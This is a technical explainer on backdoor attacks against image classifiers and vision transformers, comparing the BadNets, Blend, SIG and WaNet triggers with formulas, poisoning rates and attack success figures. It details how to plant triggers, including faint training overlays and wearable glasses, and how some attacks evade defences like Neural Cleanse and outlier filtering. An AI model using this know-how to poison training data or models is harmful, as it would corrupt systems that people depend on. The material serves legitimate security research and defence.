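# Backdoor triggers in vision transformers: how BadNets, Blend, SIG and WaNet differ

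## What is a backdoor, and how does a vision transformer read an image?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The classifier handles ordinary images about as well as a model without the backdoor, but it assigns images with one particular change to a class the attacker chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example in *BadNets*. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs, labelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained a Faster-RCNN detection network on a US traffic-sign dataset that included them. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained on clean data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real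 Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the *trigger*, the change to an input image that activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the *target class*. Four triggers have become standard. BadNets is a patch trigger, because it stamps a small pattern on one region of the image. The other three are distributed triggers, because they change the whole image. Blend faintly mixes in a second picture, SIG adds a sinusoidal wave of brightness, and WaNet bends the image slightly.

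### Measuring a backdoor attack

The attacker wants a classifier f that assigns a clean image x to its true class y, so f(x) = y, but assigns B(x), the same image with the trigger added, to a target class t, so f(B(x)) = t. Ordinary training on a poisoned training set is enough to produce one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explains that the training loss is a sum over all training images, so poisoning the set splits the loss into a clean part and a triggered part. The optimiser lowers the total by learning both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the target class.

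The *poisoning rate* is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Some papers give it as a share of the whole training set and others as a share of one class. For example, MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 of each digit. An attacker who alters 30% of the images of the digit 3 has altered about 1,800 images, which is 3% of the whole set.

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score an ASR of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set just by classifying those images correctly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), who introduced Blend in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, counted a success only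 when the model gave the target class a probability above 0.85. This is stricter than the usual rule of taking the most probable class.

*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attacker needs it to be high because a user will reject a model that performs poorly. It is hard to interpret without the accuracy of an honestly trained model of the same architecture for comparison. The average can also hide a larger drop in one class. In the road-sign experiment, the average fell by 0.7 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

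### What the attacker controls

In a *dirty-label attack*, the attacker adds the trigger to training images and changes their labels to the target class, as with the stop signs above. In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in the target class and changes no labels.

The clean-label version is harder to carry out. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explained why in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, the paper that introduced SIG. When two stop signs have different labels and only one has a yellow square, the network cannot fit both labels without using the square. But when a speed-limit sign carries the trigger and keeps its correct label, the network can fit that label from the sign itself and may never learn to rely on the trigger. The attacker therefore has to poison a larger share of the images.

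Labels are one part of the training process that an attacker may control. Guo and colleagues separate full control, where the attacker trains the model, from partial control, where someone else trains it and the attacker can only interfere with the data. The papers that introduced the four triggers assume quite different levels of control.

| Trigger | What the attacker can do in the original paper | Labels | Networks tested |
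|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (2017) | Train the model or supply a pretrained one; change data, training settings and weights, but not the architecture | Dirty-label | Small convolutional network, Faster-RCNN |
| Blend (2017) | Add a small number of labelled images, without knowing the model or the rest of the training data | Dirty-label | DeepID, VGG-Face |
| SIG (2019) | Alter a share of the target-class images, without knowing the model | Clean-label | Small convolutional network, LeNet-5 |
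| WaNet (2021) | Control all of training and deliver the finished model | Dirty-label | Small convolutional network, two versions of ResNet-18 |

These differences affect the results, so a trigger's ASR in one setting is a poor guide to its ASR in another. For some of their attacks on MNIST, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. An attacker who can only add images to somebody else's dataset cannot do this. Chen and colleagues designed their attacks for that weaker attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team who can add between a few and a few dozen images to a set of about 600,000.

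The setting also determines what a defender can do. A company that trains its own model on data from the internet can search that data for poisoned images. A customer who buys a finished model has no training set, and can only test the model or screen its input images. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) assumes a customer of this kind and leaves out defences that inspect training data.

Every network in the table is convolutional, so the original papers contain no evidence about vision transformers. Whether their results apply to transformers depends on how differently the two architectures process an image.

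### From pixels to prediction in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, by applying an architecture from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Backdoor researchers often use ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" size and 16 means that the model cuts each image into squares 16 pixels wide.

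An image of height H and width W divides into N = HW/P² squares of side P. With P = 16, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each square, together with the vector that represents it, is a *token*. Papers on vision transformers usually call the squares "patches", which can be confused with patch triggers. A square holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers. In a step called the *linear embedding*, the model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix E to produce the token's first vector, which also has 768 entries in ViT-B.

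Because the embedding is linear, an attacker who adds a fixed pattern v to the pixels of a square x changes its embedding from xE to (x + v)E = xE + vE. The token shifts by the same vector vE whatever the image shows, apart from small deviations where pixel values hit their upper or lower limit. This is true of a sinusoidal wave but not of a warp, because a warp's changes to the pixels depend on the original image.

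The vectors do not yet show where each square came from, so the model adds a learned *position embedding* to each one. Before training, these embeddings carry no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which squares are neighbours. The model also adds a [CLS] token to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. This token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image.

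The sequence then passes through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small neural network called an MLP. In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value, through learned matrices. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens by taking inner products, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. That token's output is the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form, with d the length of a key:

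Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each layer of ViT-B runs 12 such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with d = 64, and combines their outputs into one vector per token. The MLP then transforms each token separately, using the same weights for all of them, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

Neither layer replaces a token's vector. Each adds its output to it. With zₗ for the tokens after block l, and LN for a normalisation step, a block computes:

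z′ₗ = Attention(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

Each token's running vector is called the *residual stream*. After 12 blocks, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of 24 layers, two per block. Because the vector is a sum, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) could look for a trigger as a single direction in the space of these vectors.

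The model classifies the image using only the final vector of the [CLS] token and discards the other 196 vectors. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that this design forces attention to carry information between the image tokens and the [CLS] token, because the training signal arrives only through [CLS]. The [CLS] token starts with no information about the image, so a trigger can change the prediction only if attention carries some information about the trigger to [CLS].

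Patch triggers and distributed triggers differ in where that trace begins. A stamped pattern less than 16 pixels wide falls within one token or straddles two or four, and initially changes only those tokens. A distributed trigger can alter all 196. Resizing an image can increase the number of tokens a stamp touches. Many backdoor experiments use datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging such an image to 224 by 224 turns a 3-by-3 stamp into a 21-by-21 stamp, which touches at least four tokens.

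### How a convolutional network differs

A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, applying the same filters across the whole image. In the network that Gu and colleagues used for MNIST, each first-layer filter covers 5 by 5 pixels. Early layers typically respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer before, so information from opposite corners of a large image can be combined only after several layers. In a ViT, any two tokens can exchange information in the first attention layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) compared the two families and found that self-attention lets ViTs gather global information early, and that their residual connections carry features strongly from lower layers to higher ones.

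We can't tell from the architecture alone whether patch triggers work better on convolutional networks and distributed triggers work better on transformers. A convolutional network's small filters can respond to a wave or texture that repeats across the image, and a transformer's attention can focus on a single token that contains a stamped patch.

Convolutional networks and ViTs also differ in how they are trained. A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, while a ViT must learn most of this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet (1.3 million images) scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks unless they used strong regularisation, but matched or outperformed them after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. A backdoor researcher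 with a small dataset therefore has reason to start from a pretrained ViT and poison only the fine-tuning stage. If the convolutional network in the same comparison starts from random weights, the two models differ in pretraining as well as architecture.

Two relatives of ViT, DeiT and Swin, appear often in this literature. DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, keeps the ViT architecture but can be trained on ImageNet alone, with an optional extra token that learns from a second, "teacher" network. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, which starts from squares of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts attention to local windows that shift from one layer to the next. It merges neighbouring tokens as it goes deeper and has no [CLS] token.

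### Three kinds of stealth

Papers on backdoors describe many attacks as "stealthy", and the word covers three separate properties.

One difference between triggers is whether a person looking at the image notices them. Nguyen and Tran measured this with a *fooling rate*, the share of wrong answers people give when asked whether an image is genuine or carries a trigger. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%. Visibility can matter both when someone reviews the training data and when the attacker later submits a triggered image. The trigger's strength can differ between the two, and Chen et al. and Barni et al. both considered using a fainter trigger in the training images than at test time.

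A person can also check whether images match their labels. This check can expose a dirty-label attack even if the trigger is well hidden, because a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is clearly wrong. The attacker's main protection is a low poisoning rate, which leaves few wrong labels to find. Clean-label attacks avoid the problem because their poisoned images keep the correct labels. If the attacker trains the model and hands over only the result, nobody else sees the labels, so keeping them correct doesn't help hide the attack.

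The remaining property is resistance to automated defences. Guo and colleagues sort these into methods that screen incoming images, methods that examine the model, and methods that filter the training set. Neural Cleanse, which examines the model, searches for the smallest stamped pattern that pushes images into each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. Nguyen and Tran found that it easily detected their warping backdoor under standard training, even though people had trouble seeing the warp, so they changed the training procedure to evade it. Resistance also depends on the architecture. Karayalçin and colleagues report that defences that work well on convolutional networks are much less effective on vision transformers.

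## How do the patch stamp and the blended overlay work?

BadNets and Blend produce very different-looking images, but one formula covers both. For each pixel, let x be its value in the original image, k its value in the trigger pattern, and m a number between 0 and 1. The values of m for all the pixels make up the *mask*. The triggered pixel has the value

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·k

The original pixel stays unchanged where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and values in between give a weighted average of the two. BadNets sets m to 1 inside a small region and to 0 everywhere else. Blend sets m to a constant, α, across the whole image. Chen and colleagues call α the *blend ratio*.

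If a pixel has x = 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern has k = 200 at that spot, Blend with α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. A stamp gives 200 whatever the original value was.

Subtracting x from both sides gives the change to the pixel, x′ − x = m(k − x). Blend moves each pixel a fixed fraction of the way towards the pattern. With k = 200 and α = 0.2, a pixel at 100 gets brighter by 20, a pixel at 200 stays the same, and a pixel at 250 gets darker by 10. Blend is still a static trigger, because the pattern and the ratio are the same for every image, but it also fades the original picture slightly. In a vision transformer, a token whose pixels are x starts with the embedding (1 − α)xE + αkE, which is its normal embedding, slightly shrunk, plus a fixed vector. If a stamp covers a token completely, the embedding becomes kE and contains nothing from the original image.

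A faint overlay can change an image more in total than a stamp does. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a 3-by-3 stamp alters 9 pixels. If each goes from 100 to 200, the changes add up to 900. With the same values, Blend at α = 0.2 would change all 1,024 pixels by 20 each, for a total of 20,480.

### BadNets on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST and tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could activate the backdoor by accident. To poison the training set, they copied randomly chosen images, put the trigger on the copies, relabeled them, and added them alongside the originals.

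In the simplest version of the attack, triggered images of one digit i are labeled as another digit j. Gu and colleagues tested this with the single pixel on all 90 ordered pairs of digits, and the ASR was at least 99.91% for every pair. The honestly trained network had an error rate of 0.5% on clean images. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and for some pairs slightly lower.

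BadNets also reports an "all-to-all" attack, in which a triggered 0 becomes a 1, a triggered 1 becomes a 2, and so on. Because there is no single target class, the network has to recognise the digit and then shift the label. It gave the attacker's label for more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data.

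An attacker who could redesign the network might add a separate trigger detector and merge its output with the normal classifier's. Gu and colleagues instead kept the architecture fixed and tested whether ordinary training could teach the network both to classify images and to detect the trigger. When they plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks, some seemed to respond only to the trigger. Part of the model had in effect become the detector, though the network was small and the trigger simple.

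The poisoning rates in these experiments were high by later standards. Gu and colleagues say the attack succeeds "even if" triggered images make up only 10% of the training set. As that share rose, error on triggered images fell and error on clean images grew.

### Stickers on road signs

The US traffic-sign dataset has 8,612 images, which Gu and colleagues sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Besides the yellow square, they tested pictures of a bomb and a flower of about the same size. They placed all three near the bottom of the sign. The dataset includes a box around each sign, so they could scale the sticker to the sign's size, but they had no data on the sign's angle and could not tilt the sticker to match.

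| Network | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limit (ASR) | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | not measured | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The choice of picture had a modest effect on the ASR and a larger one on clean accuracy. The bomb had the highest ASR, but the network trained on it lost 12 percentage points on clean speed-limit signs, a drop that a buyer might well notice by checking accuracy for each class. The flower had almost as high an ASR and left the average accuracy intact.

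In another experiment with the yellow square, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, so each triggered sign received a random incorrect label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also tested the honestly trained network on stickered signs, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A small part of the damage therefore comes from the sticker hiding part of the sign, not from poisoning.

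The sign networks had no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest that the network may build up its detector over several layers because signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, they did find three groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present.

### What survives retraining

Many people download a trained network and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this by adapting a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch, using only clean Swedish images.

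The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% scored by a network adapted from a US model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form. The original classes no longer existed, and the trigger still lowered accuracy but gave no control over which wrong class the network chose.

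Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by multiplying the input weights of the three groups of trigger units before the model's release. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop for transfer learning in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version. With a factor of 100, the figures were 30.8% and 59.4%, and few users would accept a model that poor. The edit also requires direct access to the weights.

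Delivering a backdoored model looked feasible in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of pretrained networks, and found one model whose file did not match its published checksum. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

### Blend on faces

Chen and colleagues tested Blend on face recognition, where the attacker wants the system to mistake him for someone else. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their main network, DeepID, is a nine-layer convolutional network that takes 47-by-55-pixel images. They trained it from scratch, and it reached 97.83% accuracy without poisoning.

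The Blend experiments used two patterns, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random noise. Each pixel value in the noise image was drawn uniformly from 0 to 255, and the same image was used in every poisoned sample. To create the poisoned samples, the researchers blended the pattern into randomly chosen faces and labelled them all as one target person. To test the backdoor, they blended it into every face in the clean dataset.

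The blend ratio can be lower in training than at test time, which makes the overlay harder to notice if someone reviews the training images. With the Hello Kitty pattern, the lowest training ratio was 0.02, which can change a pixel by at most about 5 levels out of 255. The test ratio of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 levels.

The table gives the ASR for Hello Kitty at a training ratio of 0.02 and for the noise pattern at a ratio of 0.2.

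| Poisoned images | Hello Kitty, test α = 0.1 | Hello Kitty, test α = 0.2 | Noise, test α = 0.1 | Noise, test α = 0.2 | Noise, test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 230 | 48.0% | 91.8% | 5.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1,154 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100.0% |

In two of the five columns, 115 poisoned images are enough for an ASR above 80%. For Hello Kitty, this requires a test-time overlay ten times as strong as the one used in training. For noise, it requires an even mix of face and noise, which is clearly visible. More poisoned images and a stronger test overlay both raised the ASR throughout.

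A stronger overlay in training helped less reliably. When Chen and colleagues raised the Hello Kitty pattern's blend ratio in training from 0.02 to 0.05 and kept the test ratio at 0.2, the ASR fell from 83.0% to 75.4% with 115 images but rose from 91.8% to 95.7% with 230. With the noise pattern at a test ratio of 0.1, training on 1,154 images gave an ASR of 44.9% when the training ratio was 0.1 but only 14.2% when it was 0.2. A network trained on a strong pattern may not respond to a weaker one.

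The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the 600,000 images, but they all carry the same person's label. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images, so if the target were average, roughly one in five images under the target's name would be poisoned. Chen and colleagues also drew the same number of images per person in each round of training, 115,470 in all, and 115 is 0.1% of that total.

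Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in every run with up to 577 poisoned images but fell as low as 95.6% with 1,154. To check whether the network had learned this particular pattern or would react to any overlay, Chen and colleagues tried other patterns at test time, and none made the network identify the target person. The patterns alone, with no face underneath, were always identified as the target person.

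The paper also describes an attack that uses only five poisoned images and no overlay. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of a single photo to the training data, labeled as the target, and the network then classifies other noisy copies of that photo as the target too. This backdoor works only for that photo, whereas Blend works for any image with the pattern.

Results changed again with VGG-Face, a larger convolutional network. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers as pretrained on clean data and trained only the last layer on the poisoned set. With Hello Kitty (blend ratio 0.05 in training, 0.2 at test), they needed 1,154 poisoned images for an ASR of 92.7%, while DeepID had reached 95.7% with 230. With noise (0.2 in training, 0.5 at test), 11 images gave 99.9%. The clean pretrained network thus made Hello Kitty much harder to plant and noise much easier, and pretraining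 may affect triggers just as unevenly in vision transformers.

### Why glasses replaced the overlay

Blend works well when the attacker can edit the image file. It is much less practical in front of a camera, because the attacker would have to change every pixel the camera records, including the background. Chen and colleagues said they tried wearable triggers for this reason.

The trigger is a pair of glasses. In the formula, the mask is 1 where the glasses are opaque and 0 elsewhere, so this is a patch trigger like BadNets, but shaped like an accessory. With medium-sized glasses pasted digitally onto faces, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of around 90% on DeepID.

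They then combined the two ideas by setting the mask to 0.2 on the glasses during training and to 1 at test time. The training images show the glasses faintly, and the attacker later wears a real pair. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 images were again enough for an ASR above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues think the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the face, which makes them easier for the network to associate with the target. With 577 images, every pair they tried gave an ASR above 90%.

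They also tested the faint glasses against a simple filter that removes the 5% of training images furthest from the average image. The filter removed none of the poisoned images. This is not surprising, since a weak tint around the eyes changes an image far less than a different face or different lighting would.

For a physical test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in a real pair of sunglasses and in a real pair of reading glasses. Digitally edited training images alone were not enough, so the poison for each person tested also included the 20 photos of the other four people in the same glasses, along with up to 180 edited images. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached an ASR of 100% with 40 poisoned images in total, and the other three did not reach it even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though with 80 poisoned images the attack succeeded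 on at least one of the five photos of every person. Each figure is based on only five photos of one person, so it gives only a rough idea of how reliable the attack would be in practice.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general case for visible objects as physical triggers. Blurring an image, compressing it, or printing and re-photographing it can destroy a faint trigger.

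### One name, many settings

Later researchers use "BadNets" and "Blend" as names for types of trigger, and choose the details themselves. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding images poisoned with either type, mainly on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Their settings have little in common with those of the original papers.

| Trigger | Pattern | Position and strength | Images |
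|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Gu and colleagues | One bright pixel, or a few | Bottom right corner, m = 1 | Digits, 28 × 28 |
| BadNets, Gu and colleagues | Yellow square, bomb or flower | Near the bottom of the sign, scaled to it, m = 1 | US road signs |
| BadNets, Pal and colleagues | 5 × 5 coloured square | Bottom right corner | CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet subsets |
| Blend, Chen and colleagues | Hello Kitty | α of 0.02 or 0.05 in training, 0.1 or 0.2 at test | Faces |
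| Blend, Chen and colleagues | Random noise | α of 0.1 or 0.2 in training, 0.1 to 0.5 at test | Faces |
| Blend, Pal and colleagues | Random noise | α = 0.2 | CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet subsets |

Making a stamp two pixels wider can increase the number of tokens it touches in a vision transformer. When a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to 224 pixels across, a 3-by-3 stamp in the corner touches 4 tokens, while a 5-by-5 stamp becomes 35 pixels wide and touches 9. A single pixel from a 28-by-28 digit, enlarged to the same size, stays inside one token.

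The poisoning rates differ even more. In their main experiments, Pal and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, while Chen and colleagues' attack worked with a few hundred out of 600,000. Pal and colleagues also replaced the clean originals with the poisoned images, whereas Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added poisoned copies. At 10%, both triggers had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on the two ImageNet subsets. Results this close to 100% can't show which trigger is easier to learn. Any difference would show up only at lower poisoning rates or with weaker patterns.

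An attack's name also doesn't reliably indicate whether its trigger is visible. Wang and colleagues list BadNets as visible and Blend as not visible, but Blend's visibility depends on the pattern it overlays. At a blend ratio of α = 0.2, Chen and colleagues found noise hard to notice but could clearly make out Hello Kitty as a watermark.

Some variants change the mask. Pal and colleagues include Adaptive-Blend, which cuts the Hello Kitty picture into 16 pieces and uses half of them in training and all of them at test time. Half of the images with the overlay keep their correct labels, which makes the poisoned images harder to separate from the clean ones inside the network. Training with only some of the pieces resembles the faint training overlay of 2017, except that the attacker leaves out part of the picture instead of making all of it fainter.

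There is good evidence that, at least in a convolutional network, a Blend backdoor needs less than half of the pixels its trigger covers. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, searched for the smallest part of a triggered image that still produced the same output from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. For eight triggers that cover the whole image, including Blend, this part was small and scattered. They then poisoned new training sets with only that part of each trigger, which covered about 40% of the image, and left the other pixels clean. When they tested the new networks with the full trigger, the ASR was about as high as before.

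## How does the sinusoidal signal work without changing any labels?

SIG adds a faint wave of brightness to some of the training images in the target class without changing their labels, so every altered image is still correctly labeled. BadNets and Blend, as first published, relied on wrong labels.

### The wave and the ramp

Barni and colleagues add a signal v to the image, so a pixel with value x becomes x + v. In an image with m columns, the signal in row i and column j is

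v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

The amplitude Δ is the most the wave can change a pixel, on the scale from 0 to 255. The frequency f is the number of full cycles from the left edge to the right. The row number i does not appear on the right-hand side, so every row gets the same wave, which makes vertical stripes. All three colour channels also get the same wave, so the stripes are lighter and darker rather than coloured.

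For road signs 32 pixels wide, Barni and colleagues used Δ = 20 and f = 6, which makes each cycle about 5.3 columns long. In column 1 the change is 20 × sin(67.5°), or 18.5. The first eight columns look like this:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +18.5 | +14.1 | −7.7 | −20 | −7.7 | +14.1 | +18.5 | 0 |
| New value of a pixel at 100 | 118 | 114 | 92 | 80 | 92 | 114 | 118 | 100 |

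Columns 9 to 16 have the same changes with the signs reversed, and the pattern starts again at column 17. Unlike Blend, SIG changes a pixel by the same amount whatever its original value, except where the result would go below 0 or above 255. Enlarging the sign image to 224 pixels for a vision transformer makes each cycle about 37 pixels wide, a little over two tokens. Neighboring tokens in a row then receive different parts of the wave, while tokens in the same column receive the same part.

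For MNIST, the researchers used a ramp instead:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

With 28 columns and Δ = 30, the ramp adds about 1 to each pixel in the first column, 15 in the fourteenth and 30 in the last. The paper also tests a triangle signal, which rises to Δ/2 in the middle of the image and then falls again.

The choice of signal depends on the images. MNIST digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a slow ramp is hard for a person to see and easy for a network to detect. Road signs have much more texture, which masked the ramp when Barni and colleagues tested it, so they switched to a sine wave. Later researchers use the name SIG for the sine wave. The MNIST results below are therefore for the ramp, and the original evidence for the sine wave comes only from road signs.

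### How the network comes to rely on the signal

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a target class and a share of its training images.
2. The attacker adds the signal to those images and puts them back with their original labels.
3. The victim trains a network on the whole set in the usual way.
4. At test time, the attacker adds the signal to an image from any other class.

In the training set, the signal appears only in target-class images, so its presence perfectly predicts that class. Training strengthens whatever helps the network predict the labels, and the signal helps a little with every altered image. But as with any clean-label trigger, the network can usually fit the label from the object itself, and then the signal does little to improve its predictions further.

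The test is also harder than anything in the training set. When the attacker adds the wave to a stop sign, the wave has to outweigh all the features that identify the sign. A dirty-label attack trains the network on this conflict. In a clean-label attack, the signal appears only on images that already belong to the target class, so the network may learn it only as a minor hint.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) compared poisoning with wrong labels and with correct ones, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With wrong labels, a small black-and-white pattern in the corner worked very well with only about 75 poisoned images. When they put the same pattern only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for just one of the ten classes, even though they altered up to 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in the target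 class.

The researchers then made the images harder for a classifier to recognise by changing the pixels slightly before adding the pattern, while keeping the object clear to a person. With 75 of these images, the ASR passed 50% for half the classes. The network classified the images correctly during training, but its loss on them stayed high when the researchers removed the pattern, so it was relying on the pattern. This is good evidence that clean-label attacks are difficult because the real features compete with the pattern.

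Adding a little random noise to the altered images usually helped the attack, but adding a lot hurt it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on nearly unrecognisable images learns to use the trigger when the image has no other useful features, which does not prepare it to ignore a clear picture of something else.

SIG leaves the real features intact and relies on a signal that is easy to pick up. The share of altered images has to be large enough for the network to learn the signal, but not so large that the network relies on it and fails to learn what the class looks like. Barni and colleagues want the signal to be sufficient for the network to predict the target class, but not necessary. When Turner and colleagues altered every image in the target class, the network misclassified all the clean test images of that class.

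### Results on handwritten digits

Barni and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers, which reached 99% accuracy without an attack. They added the ramp to the training images with Δ = 30 and tested it at several strengths. Each cell of the table gives the ASR with Δ = 30 at test time, followed by the ASR with Δ = 60.

| Share of the target digit altered | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
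|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (about 2% of the whole set) | 77%, 91% | 23%, 34% | 28%, 45% | 67%, 86% |
| 30% (about 3%) | 71%, 88% | 67%, 86% | 49%, 77% | 73%, 88% |
| 40% (about 4%) | 85%, 96% | 69%, 88% | 70%, 86% | 91%, 99% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout. Doubling the signal's strength at test time raised the ASR in every case, by 8 to 28 percentage points. But a stronger signal isn't enough if the network has barely learned the backdoor. With 20% of the 4s altered, even Δ = 80 gave an ASR of only 44%.

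The attack's success depended a good deal on the target digit. With 20% of the images altered, it worked three times as often for 2 as for 4. Altering more images usually helped, and the attack weakened quickly below 20%. For 2, though, the ASR fell slightly between 20% and 30%, so small differences in the table probably don't mean much.

### Results on road signs

Barni and colleagues tested the sine wave on the 16 largest classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, with about 1,000 training images each. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that reached about 98% accuracy without an attack. They added the signal, with amplitude Δ = 20 and frequency f = 6, to 20% of the target class, roughly 200 images or 1.25% of the whole set. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% for every class.

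The attack was less reliable on traffic signs than on digits. Across several wave strengths at test time, the ASR ranged from 73% to 83% for one speed-limit sign, 39% to 87% for another, 52% to 93% for a prohibition sign, and 26% to 78% for a danger sign. Barni and colleagues concluded that the wave often has to be rather strong at test time. Altering more of the target class did not help much.

These figures are also higher than an ordinary ASR would be, because each one averages only the seven classes, out of 15, on which the attack succeeded most often. A reported 83% could be as low as 39% over all 15 if the attack never worked on the other eight. Speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to turn into another speed limit, presumably because the wave has less to outweigh when the two signs already look alike.

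Another experiment planted two backdoors in one network, with f = 6 for a speed-limit sign and f = 3 for a prohibition sign. With Δ = 40 at test time, the ASR was 80% for the first and 56% for the second, again over the seven best classes. With Δ = 60, it was 90% and 67%. This shows that the network had learned to distinguish the two frequencies, at least much of the time, rather than react to any stripes.

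### What correct labels cost

Correct labels protect the attacker from checks that look for mislabelled images. Turner and colleagues tried one such check on a dirty-label attack with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted, and looked at the worst 300. About 20 of those were poisoned, and many were plainly mislabelled.

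The attacker has to alter more images in return for this protection. Barni and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude, because they needed 20% to 40% and an earlier attack that changed labels needed 1% to 4%. They do not say what the 1% to 4% is a share of. If it is a share of the whole training set, most of the gap disappears, because 20% to 40% of the images of one MNIST digit is only 2% to 4% of the set. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Turner and colleagues is better evidence because it kept the trigger and the network the same, though the trigger was a patch, not a wave.

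The size of the target class also limits how many images an attacker can poison. Wang and colleagues tested SIG with unchanged labels on a set of 15 dog breeds with 1,300 training images each, using f = 6 and a stronger amplitude of Δ = 40. Poisoning 5% of the set meant altering 975 images, or 75% of the target class. The ASR was 84% on both ResNet-18 and VGG19, another convolutional network. They could not run SIG at 10% because it required 1,950 images of a breed that had only 1,300.

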